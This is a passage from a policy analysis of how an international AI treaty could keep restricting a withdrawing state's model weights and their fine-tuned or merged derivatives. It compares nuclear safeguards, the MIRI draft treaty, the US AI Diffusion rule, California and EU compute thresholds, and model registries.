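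Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the NPT, wanted binding rules to keep safeguards in force after a state withdraws (Goldschmidt 2015, *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close The Next NPT Loophole*). By 2020 he had drafted a programme, which Ford summarises. Under it, the Security Council would require irreversible safeguards on a departing state's sensitive fuel facilities and forbid it to make weapons with anything that had been under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, would refuse to transfer anything without the same guarantee.

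Goldschmidt suggested that the Council could declare in advance that any notice of withdrawal threatens international peace, or could limit this declaration to states that the IAEA had already found in breach of their safeguards obligations. The narrower version would probably be easier to agree on, but an equivalent rule for AI would not cover State A, which broke no rules before it left.

None of these proposals has become an agreed NPT rule, often for reasons that had little to do with withdrawal. The 2015 conference failed because of a dispute over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The 2022 conference failed because Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference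 Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Its president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the draft forward, so the conference adopted nothing on withdrawal. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. The next conference is due in 2031, according to hassanelbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*.

A review conference that works by consensus would be a poor place to add a survival clause to an AI treaty, because one state could block the text over an unrelated dispute.

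### Nuclear material and model weights compared

Even a well-drafted nuclear clause relies on physical facts about uranium and reactors, and few of these hold for weights.

| Feature | Nuclear material and equipment | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Often a foreign government or company, which can set terms before the sale | None, if the state trained the model with its own chips and methods |
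| Counting | Inspectors weigh and measure it, so a missing quantity leaves a gap in the accounts | The original file is still there after someone copies it |
| Return | The supplier can take the item back, although some used material is hard to accept | The holder can hand over a file and keep a duplicate |
| Use | A reactor uses up its fuel and produces plutonium in amounts that experts can estimate | Running the model leaves the weights unchanged |

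Counting matters most for enforcement. If inspectors recorded 40 kilograms of plutonium in a store last year and find 38 today, the state has to explain the difference. Finding the one recorded copy of Model M would tell them very little, because State A could have a second copy in another building. The right of return has the same weakness, because for weights it could only mean a duty to delete every copy, which the other parties could not confirm.

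The difference in use affects how long a restriction should last. The US-UK agreement lets the parties release material once it is no longer usable for nuclear purposes. Model M will still run in 20 years as it does now, so it would never qualify for release under an equivalent test, even though it may be nearly worthless by then if far better models are freely available. The drafters would have to base the end of the restriction on what other models can do, or pick a date.

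Legally, model weights are more like technology than fuel, since they are information. US law controls most nuclear information less strictly than reactors. Kerr and Nikitin note that exporters can send most of it without a section 123 agreement, apart from a protected category that includes weapons design. The US-UK survival clause continues while covered material, equipment or facilities remain, but its list does not include technology by itself. If only the know-how were left, the clause would no longer apply. An AI treaty that borrowed this wording would have to name weights expressly to cover them.

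How strongly the nuclear precedent applies to State A depends on where its model came from, and it applies most strongly to a model that other parties trained and then gave to State A. Those parties could set terms before handing over the weights, much as the United States does before it ships a reactor. State A would have agreed to the terms in exchange for something it wanted, and the suppliers would know exactly which file they had sent. They could require State A to get their consent before passing the model on or training it further, and could put these conditions in a separate supply agreement that would stay in force after State A left the treaty.

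The supplier's claim is weaker, but still reasonable, for a model that State A trained on imported chips. The chips correspond to the American reactor. State A chose the data and wrote the code, just as a reactor's owner may mine its own uranium, but the supplier can still claim a say over the product. The claim would be harder to establish if the only foreign contribution was an unpublished training method. Section 123 covers plants built with American know-how, which sets a precedent, but State A could say that its engineers worked out the method themselves.

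If State A trained Model M on domestic chips with published methods, the supply precedent gives the remaining parties no claim over it, because they sold State A nothing on which they could have placed conditions. They could refuse to export chips to State A, but that would matter only if State A needed them. The relevant nuclear comparison is the 2015 proposal to keep a departing state's own peaceful facilities under safeguards, which the NPT's members never adopted. Any lasting restriction on Model M would have to come from a promise State A made in the AI treaty itself.

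## What a post-exit clause for AI models would say

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone building artificial superintelligence, have written the fullest draft of an AI treaty so far. The draft's working definition of superintelligence is an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its exit terms go further than any the team readily found in earlier treaties. A state that leaves would have to give up its AI chips, but no article directly restricts the model weights it already holds.

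### Leaving under the MIRI draft

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, like the NPT, lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement from day to day. During that year, it must help this body and the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, certify that it will be unable to develop, train, post-train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. Post-training means any training after the expensive first stage, including fine-tuning.

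To meet this requirement, the state must send every covered chip cluster abroad to a place the council approves, or permanently disable it, and do the same with its equipment for making advanced chips. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A large country would therefore lose all its AI data centres, including those it built before joining.

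Under Article XII, members may take "Protective Actions" against any state, including one that has left the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence. They should normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. They must state publicly what they are targeting and stop once the threat is over. Members also agree not to treat such an action as aggression, but that promise would no longer bind a state that had left.

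The draft's limits on members depend on how much computation a training run uses:

| Threshold | Computation | Rule for members |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict post-training | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | No further training of an existing model may exceed it |
| Monitored | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Any larger run needs a report in advance and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |

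Model M took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so State A could have trained it under this draft only with a special exemption. States would also join the treaty with older models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained above the strict threshold by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. They think a treaty could not feasibly stop people from using those, but could stop anyone from modifying them on a large scale.

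### Chips without weights

State A could comply fully with Article XV and still keep Model M's 2-terabyte weights file. It could run the model again if it later made or smuggled in enough chips, or it could sell the weights to a country that had chips. The remaining parties might argue that weights count as "ASI-enabling assets", which a departing state must remove or disable. But the draft's only example of such an asset is chip-making equipment, and sending the file abroad achieves nothing if State A keeps a copy.

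Even the hardware State A could keep would let it fine-tune Model M. Sixteen H100s are within the limit, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 7.3 days. Fine-tuning Model M on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or roughly four and a half days at that rate. Memory would be a tighter constraint than speed. The 16 chips hold about 1.3 terabytes, so State A would have to compress the model's weights to one byte each and train only a small set of added weights.

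Article XII would probably not cover most of this either, because selling the weights or running Model M for a tax office would not exceed the draft's training limits. A very large post-training run on Model M might justify a Protective Action, since the draft presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond those limits is aimed at superintelligence. State A could reply that the limits bind only members.

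MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to the draft, justifies this approach by arguing that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs.

Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models from being trained at all, because a treaty signed after such models exist would also have to control how people run them, which is more invasive. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is already less convincing, because AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. There is therefore more reason for a treaty signed today to restrict the models as well as the chips.

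The certification process also has weaknesses. State A has a duty to cooperate, but Article XV doesn't postpone its exit if the inspectors are still unsatisfied after 12 months. A departing council member would be in an even stronger position, because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft doesn't suspend that veto when one of them gives notice.

The drafters have little confidence in the specific exit terms and expect governments to renegotiate them heavily. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an almost identical exit article. It comes with a warning that the writers are not well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses. Under this version, a 15-member council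 decides most questions by majority, so a departing great power could not block certification alone.

### Exit terms in other proposals

An earlier draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has the opposite gap. It would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. This covers almost everything a state could do with Model M. But a state may leave six months after the UN Secretary-General receives its notice, and none of the prohibitions would bind it after that. A post-exit clause could use this list of prohibited acts and keep some of them prohibited after a state leaves.

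Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states give 4 months' notice before withdrawing. He imagines that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. He chose 4 months because the fastest completed frontier data centre took around that long to build. The fastest planned one of a gigawatt will take 12. A 4-month notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010.

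MIRI's 12-month notice period gives inspectors time to dismantle State A's data centres, while Finke's 4-month period lets State A respond to a rival. Restricting Model M takes less time than moving thousands of chips, as long as the treaty body already has a record of the model. Four months might then be enough to check the records and confirm which companies hold copies.

Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. His proposed treaty would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing its limits or extended it by two more years. He recommends no duty concerning models that a departing state has already trained. He assumes that states can't switch off each other's chips, so their main reason to comply would be fear of losing their reputation. A clause that kept restricting those models after a state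 left would depend on the same fear, even though the state had just shown it was willing to leave.

### Choices for the drafters

The clause would work better if it covered every model that needed a licence, whether or not State A obtained one. Covering only licensed models would be simpler, since the treaty body would have a list of them, but it would restrict Model M, which State A declared, while leaving any model it had trained in secret unrestricted. The drafters would also have to decide whether to cover models that State A trained before it joined. State A could agree to restrict those too, though it would probably want something in return.

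Models from other members need separate rules. If State B gave State A a finished model, the treaty could require State A to delete it on leaving, and the supply agreement could repeat that duty. A harder case is a model that the two states trained together, with each keeping a copy. After leaving, State A would be barred from publishing its copy, while State B might be free to publish an identical one. State A would have good reason to call that unfair, and the restriction would be pointless once State B had published. The treaty could bar both states from releasing a joint model and let State A keep using it through State B's servers.

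A ban on transfer probably gives the other states the most protection for the least burden on State A. State A would lose some sales, but its hospitals and ministries could keep using Model M. The ban would also cover publication, the one breach that nobody can reverse. A ban on deployment would be a much greater burden, since State A would have to replace Model M everywhere it was in use, so drafters might limit it to military purposes. A ban on further training would burden State A less, but a fine-tuning run that takes days on 16 chips would be very hard to detect. Deletion would make the other bans unnecessary if State A carried it out, but no one could confirm that it had.

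If a private company owns Model M, State A's domestic law would have to keep restricting the model after the exit. Ideally, State A should pass that law when it joins the treaty. Otherwise the company could move its headquarters and the weights to a country outside the treaty during the notice period. A treaty can't bind a state that never accepted it, so the contract for any sale the clause permitted would have to impose the restrictions on the buyer.

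An end date would make these terms easier to accept. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that trend continued, matching Model M would take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP about three and a half years after its training, and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP after seven and a half. By then, someone with 16 H100s could train an equivalent in about a week. State A trained Model M in year three and left in year five or six, so this would be roughly five years after its exit. Limits on AI research, which the MIRI draft also contains, could slow the trend and justify a longer restriction.

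### A model clause

The clause below takes the stricter option on most of these questions. Its wording is invented for Model M and is not taken from any existing draft.

> 1. A Party that withdraws shall not deploy, transfer or further train any covered model, and shall prevent any person under its jurisdiction or control from doing so.
>
> 2. A covered model is any model for which this Treaty required the Party to obtain a licence, and any derivative of that model.
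>
> 3. These duties apply from the date of notice until five years after the withdrawal takes effect, or until two-thirds of the remaining Parties agree to end them.
>
> 4. This Article, and the Articles on records, inspection and disputes, remain in force for that period despite the withdrawal. No Party may withdraw from them separately.

State A's lawyers would find something to dispute in almost every phrase:

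| Words | What State A could argue | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "withdraws" | It has only suspended its participation, as Russia did with the New START nuclear treaty | Apply the clause to suspension too |
| "deploy" | Its own researchers are testing Model M, not deploying it | Forbid running the model, with listed exceptions |
| "transfer" | It sells answers from Model M, and the weights never leave the building | Name access as well as weights |
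| "further train" | It averaged Model M's weights with another model's, which involves no training | Forbid any change or addition to the weights |
| "prevent" | It made publication a crime, and a thief published the weights anyway | Set a minimum standard of security |
| "jurisdiction or control" | The company that owns Model M is now foreign | Cover any company that held the model on the date of notice |
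| "required … a licence" | It trained the model in several runs, each below the limit | Add up all the computation behind the weights |
| "derivative" | It has changed the model so much that it is a new one | Define how much change is enough |
| "date of notice" | A minister's speech was not a formal notice | Have the treaty body confirm the date in writing |
| "two-thirds … agree" | Its rivals are refusing to release a harmless model | Let an independent panel decide |

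Some of these repairs create new problems. If "deploy" covers every use, State A can't run Model M even to check it for security flaws. An independent panel would need access to the weights to judge whether the model was harmless, and State A might not want to hand them over.

The drafters could borrow some of the wording on training from Scher and colleagues, who define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This definition covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but it does not clearly cover merging two finished models or storing the weights at lower precision. How far the clause should cover such derived models is as much a technical question as a legal one.

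Because of Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, paragraph 4 names the other articles that survive, including the one on inspection.

### Delaying the exit instead

A treaty could also keep State A from leaving until it has dealt with its models. During the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement, a draft article let a state leave one year after the depositary received its notice. AILAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries, proposed that a state's exit take effect only after its current commitment to limit emissions had expired and it had fulfilled all the duties connected to that commitment.

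The proposal never got beyond the negotiating text. The final agreement kept the one-year notice period and barred states from giving notice during the first three years, but these limits did little to restrain a government determined to leave. Finke notes that the United States has since used the exit article twice.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons delays withdrawal. A state must give 12 months' notice, and if it is involved in an armed conflict, it remains bound until the conflict ends. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined, and no member has tried to leave, so the delay is untested.

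Delaying State A's exit would keep it a party to the treaty, so inspectors would keep their ordinary rights and nobody would need to argue about which duties survive. A delay would suit tasks that State A can finish, such as giving the treaty body a reference copy of Model M's weights or passing a law that binds the model's owner. But it would not suit a promise never to transfer Model M, because State A could never finish keeping that promise and so could never leave.

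The remaining parties might also abuse the delay by refusing to accept that State A had finished. A fixed limit, such as two years from the date of notice, would protect State A, but it would also let State A leave without finishing once the limit passed. The best arrangement is probably a short list of tasks that State A must complete before it leaves, with a time limit, and a survival clause for the promises that have to last longer.

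### Whether states would still join

The main objection to heavy exit terms is that they discourage states from joining. Finke expects governments to prefer an AI agreement with a plausible way out, because their view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields. If the treaty leaves them too little freedom, they become more likely to violate it. A government considering the MIRI draft would have to accept that a later government that wanted to leave must first dismantle the country's AI industry.

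Scher and colleagues reply that staying out would be worse. Under their draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and could also ban them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Members could buy chips and run existing models under supervision without fearing an attack on their data centres. A state would therefore compare what it would lose by leaving later with what it would lose by never having the chips. Scher and colleagues also assume that at least some world leaders would already be quite worried about superintelligence, so members would work to keep AI hardware away from outsiders.

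This is a reasonable answer for a country that imports its chips, once both the United States and China are enforcing the treaty. It is much weaker for those two countries at the start, when no coalition exists to deny them anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging chip supply chain, and that the permanent members of the Security Council will join only if it serves their interests. Each founder would be promising to disarm itself technologically if it left the treaty, with its main rival inspecting the process.

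Their draft also includes measures that apply while states are still members, to limit the damage if one leaves. The council can cap the world's annual chip production so that no member builds up a stockpile. It must also approve trade in chip-making equipment between members, after considering the risk that the buyer will withdraw. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out, including mutual kill switches in data centres. All of these measures would make membership less attractive, but they don't rely on the good faith of a state that has already left.

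The model clause would burden State A much less than Article XV would, because State A would keep its chips and could start training a replacement for Model M as soon as it left. Governments that would reject losing their data centres might accept such a clause, especially if it banned only transfers and expired after five years. However, the clause would give governments a reason to keep models out of the registry while they were still members, since the remaining parties would find it much harder to restrict a model they did not know about.

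## Which fine-tuned and merged models the restriction would reach

The model clause covers Model M and "any derivative" of it. A treaty that named only Model M would be easy to evade. State A could lightly fine-tune Model M, name the result Model M1 and sell it. On a strict reading, the treaty would not cover M1, even though M1 would have nearly all of Model M's abilities.

Covering every descendant would restrict too many models. State A's ministries, banks and software companies might all build on Model M, and others might build on their versions. If developers made three new versions of every existing one each year, one model would become 1,024 in five years. The treaty would restrict all of them, including many harmless products such as tax-form assistants.

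### What each technique leaves of Model M

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, but usually only slightly, because the model can already do most of what the developer wants. A weight of 0.4137 might become 0.4141.

A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, the extra weights encode a correction to each layer of the model. A layer whose weights form a 10,000 by 10,000 grid has 100 million weights. LoRA might train two thin grids, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, and multiply them to get a full-size grid of corrections. The two thin grids contain 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% of the layer's original count. At the same ratio, an adapter for Model M would take up about 6 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the model.

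The adapter file contains none of Model M's weights and is useless without them. State A could therefore argue that selling an adapter transfers nothing the treaty covers, even if the buyer already has a copy of Model M and ends up with a new derivative. The clause would have to name adapters to rule out this argument.

Merging combines the weights of two trained models, most simply by averaging each pair of matching weights. For models of Model M's size, this takes about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations, roughly as many as Model M uses to produce a single token. Averaging works best when both models are derived from the same original model. Models that started from different random weights store similar knowledge in different places, so averaging them usually produces a model that outputs nonsense.

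Pruning deletes weights or whole layers that contribute little and leaves the rest unchanged. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight instead of two bytes would shrink Model M from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels. Developers often fine-tune a pruned or quantized model to recover lost accuracy, but they don't have to.

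Merging, pruning and quantization need almost no training computation. This complicates a treaty, because most existing legal rules use the amount of computation a developer added to distinguish a model from its derivatives.

### The US AI Diffusion rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, was the first US export control on model weights. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in the entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

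The rule added entry 4E091 to the US list of controlled items. This entry required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, although exports to companies from 18 friendly countries could qualify for an exception. Fine-tuning and any other later training counted toward that total. Model M, at 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would have fallen below the threshold.

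The rule also applied to models that companies trained abroad on chips under US control. A note extended it to versions "further trained or modified" by fine-tuning, quantization or other techniques. The bureau explained that a developer could not avoid the rule by using uncontrolled chips for the later training. The note set no limit on how much a model could change and still be covered, so it is the best existing wording for a treaty to borrow.

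Models derived from published models had a separate test. A company could take an open-weight model, train it further and export the resulting closed model without a licence, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent, whichever was higher. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau gives the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The base for the 25 percent is also unclear. The rule refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes with that number. One defines "operations", and the other discusses the operations needed to match the most advanced published model. This probably explains why two law firms disagree. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* treats the training of the most advanced open-weight model as the base, while Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) refers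 to 25 percent of "the total training" operations.

A treaty that used a percentage would have to name the base, because the choice could decide whether a company needs a licence. Suppose a company adds 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to a published model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, when the most advanced published model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The addition is 20% of the most advanced model's training and 23% of the new model's total, so the company needs no licence on either firm's reading. But the addition is 30% of the original model's training, so the company would need a licence if that were the base.

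The rule let approved data centres outside the friendly countries fine-tune a controlled model without further permission, again with a limit of 25 percent of the original's training operations. The fine-tuned model remained under control because its training, including the original's, still totalled at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### Published weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and considered the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also wanted small research groups and businesses, such as makers of translation apps, to be able to keep using open-weight models.

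China has proposed a similar exemption. In October 2026 its commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that a company that open-sourced a controlled technology would still need a licence but would get it automatically.

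The spokesperson also said that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would generally count as an export, but that selling access to it or running a lightweight version on a local device would not. Developers often make lightweight versions by quantizing or pruning a larger model. China's controls may therefore exclude this kind of derivative, which the US rule expressly covered.

An exemption for published weights would be dangerous in a post-exit clause, because State A could exempt Model M and all its descendants by publishing the model in year six. The drafters could avoid this by exempting only models that their developers had lawfully published before the date of notice.

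### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also treats the total as cumulative. If one developer kept adding 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to Model M, the model would exceed the threshold at the thirteenth addition. If 13 companies made one addition each, probably none of them would count as a "frontier developer", because the definition depends on how much computation each company itself used.

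SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would instead have treated a fine-tuned covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost over $10 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The bill also had a much wider term, "post-training modification", which a California State Assembly analysis says included removing a model's safeguards, giving it tools or data, and combining it with other software. A treaty that defined derivatives so widely might cover a hospital's records system because Model M was built into it.

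The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) sets a threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The threshold is one-third of the original model's training computation. The Commission did not want to treat every fine-tune as a new model, and even above the threshold it limits the company's duties to the modification.

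The Commission had first considered a far lower threshold. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts it at about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a third of the draft's threshold for general-purpose models. Fine-tuning Model M on a billion tokens would have crossed it. Under the final guidelines, a company would have to use about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to modify Model M before crossing the threshold, more than 4,000 times as much. Freshfields explains that if the company could not find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold would be a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For Model M, that is only a quarter of the threshold based on its actual training compute.

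The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission may change it, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). The test also applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a model still counts as the same model after any changes its original provider makes, before or after release.

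The table applies each line to Model M for comparison, although several of these rules would not have covered a model of its size.

| Rule | Added training needed to cross the line | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule, for models built on published weights | More than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The exemption no longer applies |
| AI Diffusion rule, for approved data centres | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | The data centre needs permission |
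| SB 53 | More than 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | The developer's duties begin |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, costing over $10 million | The result is a new covered model |
| EU guidelines | More than about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | The modifier becomes a provider |

Crossing any of these thresholds brings more regulation. None of them was designed to determine when a descendant model has changed so much that it is no longer restricted, which is what State A would want to know.

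The AI Diffusion rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. A closed model could therefore become free to export when someone else published a better one. The rule gave models no other way out of the restriction, however much they had been changed.

### A chain of fine-tunes

Suppose the treaty bans only transfers after exit, so State A may keep training Model M at home but may not sell the weights. Under the full model clause, the training itself would be a breach. State A fine-tunes Model M into M1, M1 into M2, and M2 into M3, adding 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each time. It then wants to sell M3.

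Suppose also that the drafters borrowed the 25 percent figure as a threshold, so that a derivative becomes a new, unrestricted model once the added training exceeds 25 percent of Model M's original 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They could apply the threshold to each training step separately or to the total across all steps. Alternatively, they could set no threshold, and derivatives would stay restricted however much training was added.

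| Model | Total added training | Share of the original | Per-step rule | Cumulative rule | No exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 12.5% | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| M2 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 25% | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| M3 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 37.5% | Covered | Free | Covered |

Under the cumulative rule, State A may sell M3, even though nearly three-quarters of the computation used to make it went into Model M's original training. The EU's one-third figure would give the same result unless the drafters also copied the EU's exception for the original provider. With that exception, M3 would still count as Model M if the original developer made the modifications, but State A could avoid this by having another company make them.

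State A could avoid the per-step rule by doing all the training in a single run of 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and selling the result. This makes the rule less strict than it looks when the training is split into steps that are each too small to end the restriction. State A gains by combining runs because crossing this threshold ends a restriction. Crossing a threshold usually brings new duties, which gives developers a reason to split a large run into small ones, and California's cumulative count prevents that.

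Either rule would let State A escape the restriction by training the model further with slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That would take about a week on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at the speed Scher and colleagues estimate for them. The training would not have to improve the model, because the computation would count even if State A made each adjustment so small that the weights hardly changed. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that computation thresholds in general have a similar weakness, because they use computation as a proxy for a model's abilities and abilities as a proxy for its risk, and a proxy becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

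A rule with no exit avoids these problems, and it is the only one of the three that State A could not get around by spending more on training. Its drawback is that the number of covered models keeps growing until the whole restriction expires.

### Merges, foreign derivatives and private firms

Suppose State A merges Model M with Model K, which the treaty does not cover. A test based on added computation cannot determine whether the restriction covers the merged model, because merging takes almost no computation. State A could influence the result of a test based on how much of the merged model comes from Model M, because it chooses the proportions. It might take 90% of each weight from Model K, or copy only the layers of Model M that made it good at chemistry.

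The simplest rule covers any merge that includes a covered model but leaves Model K on its own free. This will seem harsh if Model M contributed very little, but simple averaging needs two closely related models, so Model K would often be a descendant of Model M and already covered. In other cases, State A could ask the treaty body for an exemption and would have to show that Model M's contribution was trivial.

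A derivative made abroad is harder to restrict. Suppose State A lawfully sold Model M to a company in State C, which never joined the treaty, and the company fine-tuned the model after State A left. In the AI Diffusion rule, the United States claimed authority over foreign-made models based on the chips used to produce them. Countries that make chips could try the same through their own export laws, but they would have no such claim if the company used other chips throughout.

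The treaty could still bind State A. Without a rule on foreign derivatives, State A could have the company in State C do the forbidden training and then buy back the result. The clause should therefore put the same limits on State A's using or passing on any derivative of Model M as it puts on Model M itself, regardless of who made the derivative.

The clause would have to cover derivatives made before the date of notice as well as those made after it. Otherwise, State A could have Model M fine-tuned the day before notice and keep an unrestricted copy. The clause would therefore also cover earlier commercial derivatives, such as a version of Model M that a medical software company in State A fine-tuned in year four, with the treaty body's approval, and sells to hospitals.

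The company could fairly object that it had nothing to do with State A's decision to leave. The drafters could let it keep running the model for existing customers and forbid it only from handing over the weights. State A should also make the restriction a condition of using Model M from the start, so that the company knows about it before investing. A foreign buyer might later acquire the company, and China's interim rules are a useful precedent for that case. Until the new export list takes effect, China's Ministry of Commerce requires companies to register before the owner or controller of a listed technology becomes foreign.

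### A broad or a narrow definition

The main argument for a broad definition is that light fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or adapt it to military planning, so a definition that exempts lightly modified models exempts some of the most dangerous ones. A broad definition also gives the parties less to dispute, since they need to establish only that a model descends from Model M, not how much it has changed.

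The argument for a narrow restriction is that a broad one would burden too many products. The European Commission set a high threshold because it thought most fine-tuning should not carry a provider's duties, and a state deciding whether to join a treaty would have the same worry on a larger scale. If its whole software industry built on Model M, a broad restriction would cover all of those products once the state left the treaty. Many of them would be less capable than models anyone could download, so restricting them would protect nobody. Companies might build on foreign models instead of Model M.

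The broad definition suits a ban on transferring weights, because companies could still use and fine-tune their own derivatives. With a ban on deployment, the same definition would shut down much of an economy unless the ban covered only particular uses.

There also needs to be a way to lift the restriction on covered models other than added training. The AI Diffusion rule's comparison with published models is the most promising, since it would lift the restriction on Model M and its descendants once they gave their holder no advantage over published models. The comparison would have to ignore anything State A had published itself, or State A could end the restriction on Model M by publishing it. This test would be more precise than the model clause's fixed end date, but easier to dispute.

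Neither definition covers a student model trained by distillation, and both depend on the remaining parties being able to prove that a model descends from Model M when State A presents it as new.

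## Recording covered models and recognising their descendants

To show that State A's "new" model descends from Model M, the remaining parties need a record of Model M for comparison. They have to collect that record while State A is still a member, because their inspectors may lose access when the state leaves. What they can establish afterwards depends on whether they can obtain the suspect model's weights or can only query it.

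### What a registry entry could contain

The simplest entry is a declaration in which State A would report who trained Model M, where and when, how its layers are arranged, who holds copies, and whether the training started from another model's weights. The last item matters because if State A built Model M on a published model, every other model built on the same one will resemble Model M. The treaty body would have to rule out this shared origin as the explanation before accusing anyone.

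The entry would also give the training computation, 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Model M. This shows that the model needed a licence, but it does little to identify the model later, because an inspector can't determine the figure from the finished weights.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, would calculate a 64-character string from Model M's 2 terabytes. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces it too. State A could submit the hash without revealing the weights. If inspectors later found a file with the same hash, they could be practically certain that it was Model M.

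The hash no longer matches once anything in the file changes. If State A alters one weight from 0.4137 to 0.4141, the new hash bears no resemblance to the old one. Saving the same weights in another number format has the same effect. The registry could store a separate hash for each layer, which would help it recognise some derivatives, since pruning can leave whole layers untouched and an adapter leaves all the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning changes every layer, so none of the hashes would match.

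A hash also doesn't show which model the file contains. State A could submit the hash of a worthless file and keep Model M off the record. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch State A's engineers calculate the hash on the servers that run Model M, and test that the hashed file performs as declared.

### Depositing checkpoints

Article IV of the treaty draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book requires a party to report any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before it starts, supply all the training code, and give the treaty's agency supervised access to the data. If the agency then requests checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during or at the end of training, the party must hand them over. The agency must store them securely, and it may share information about a declared run only if it finds a violation.

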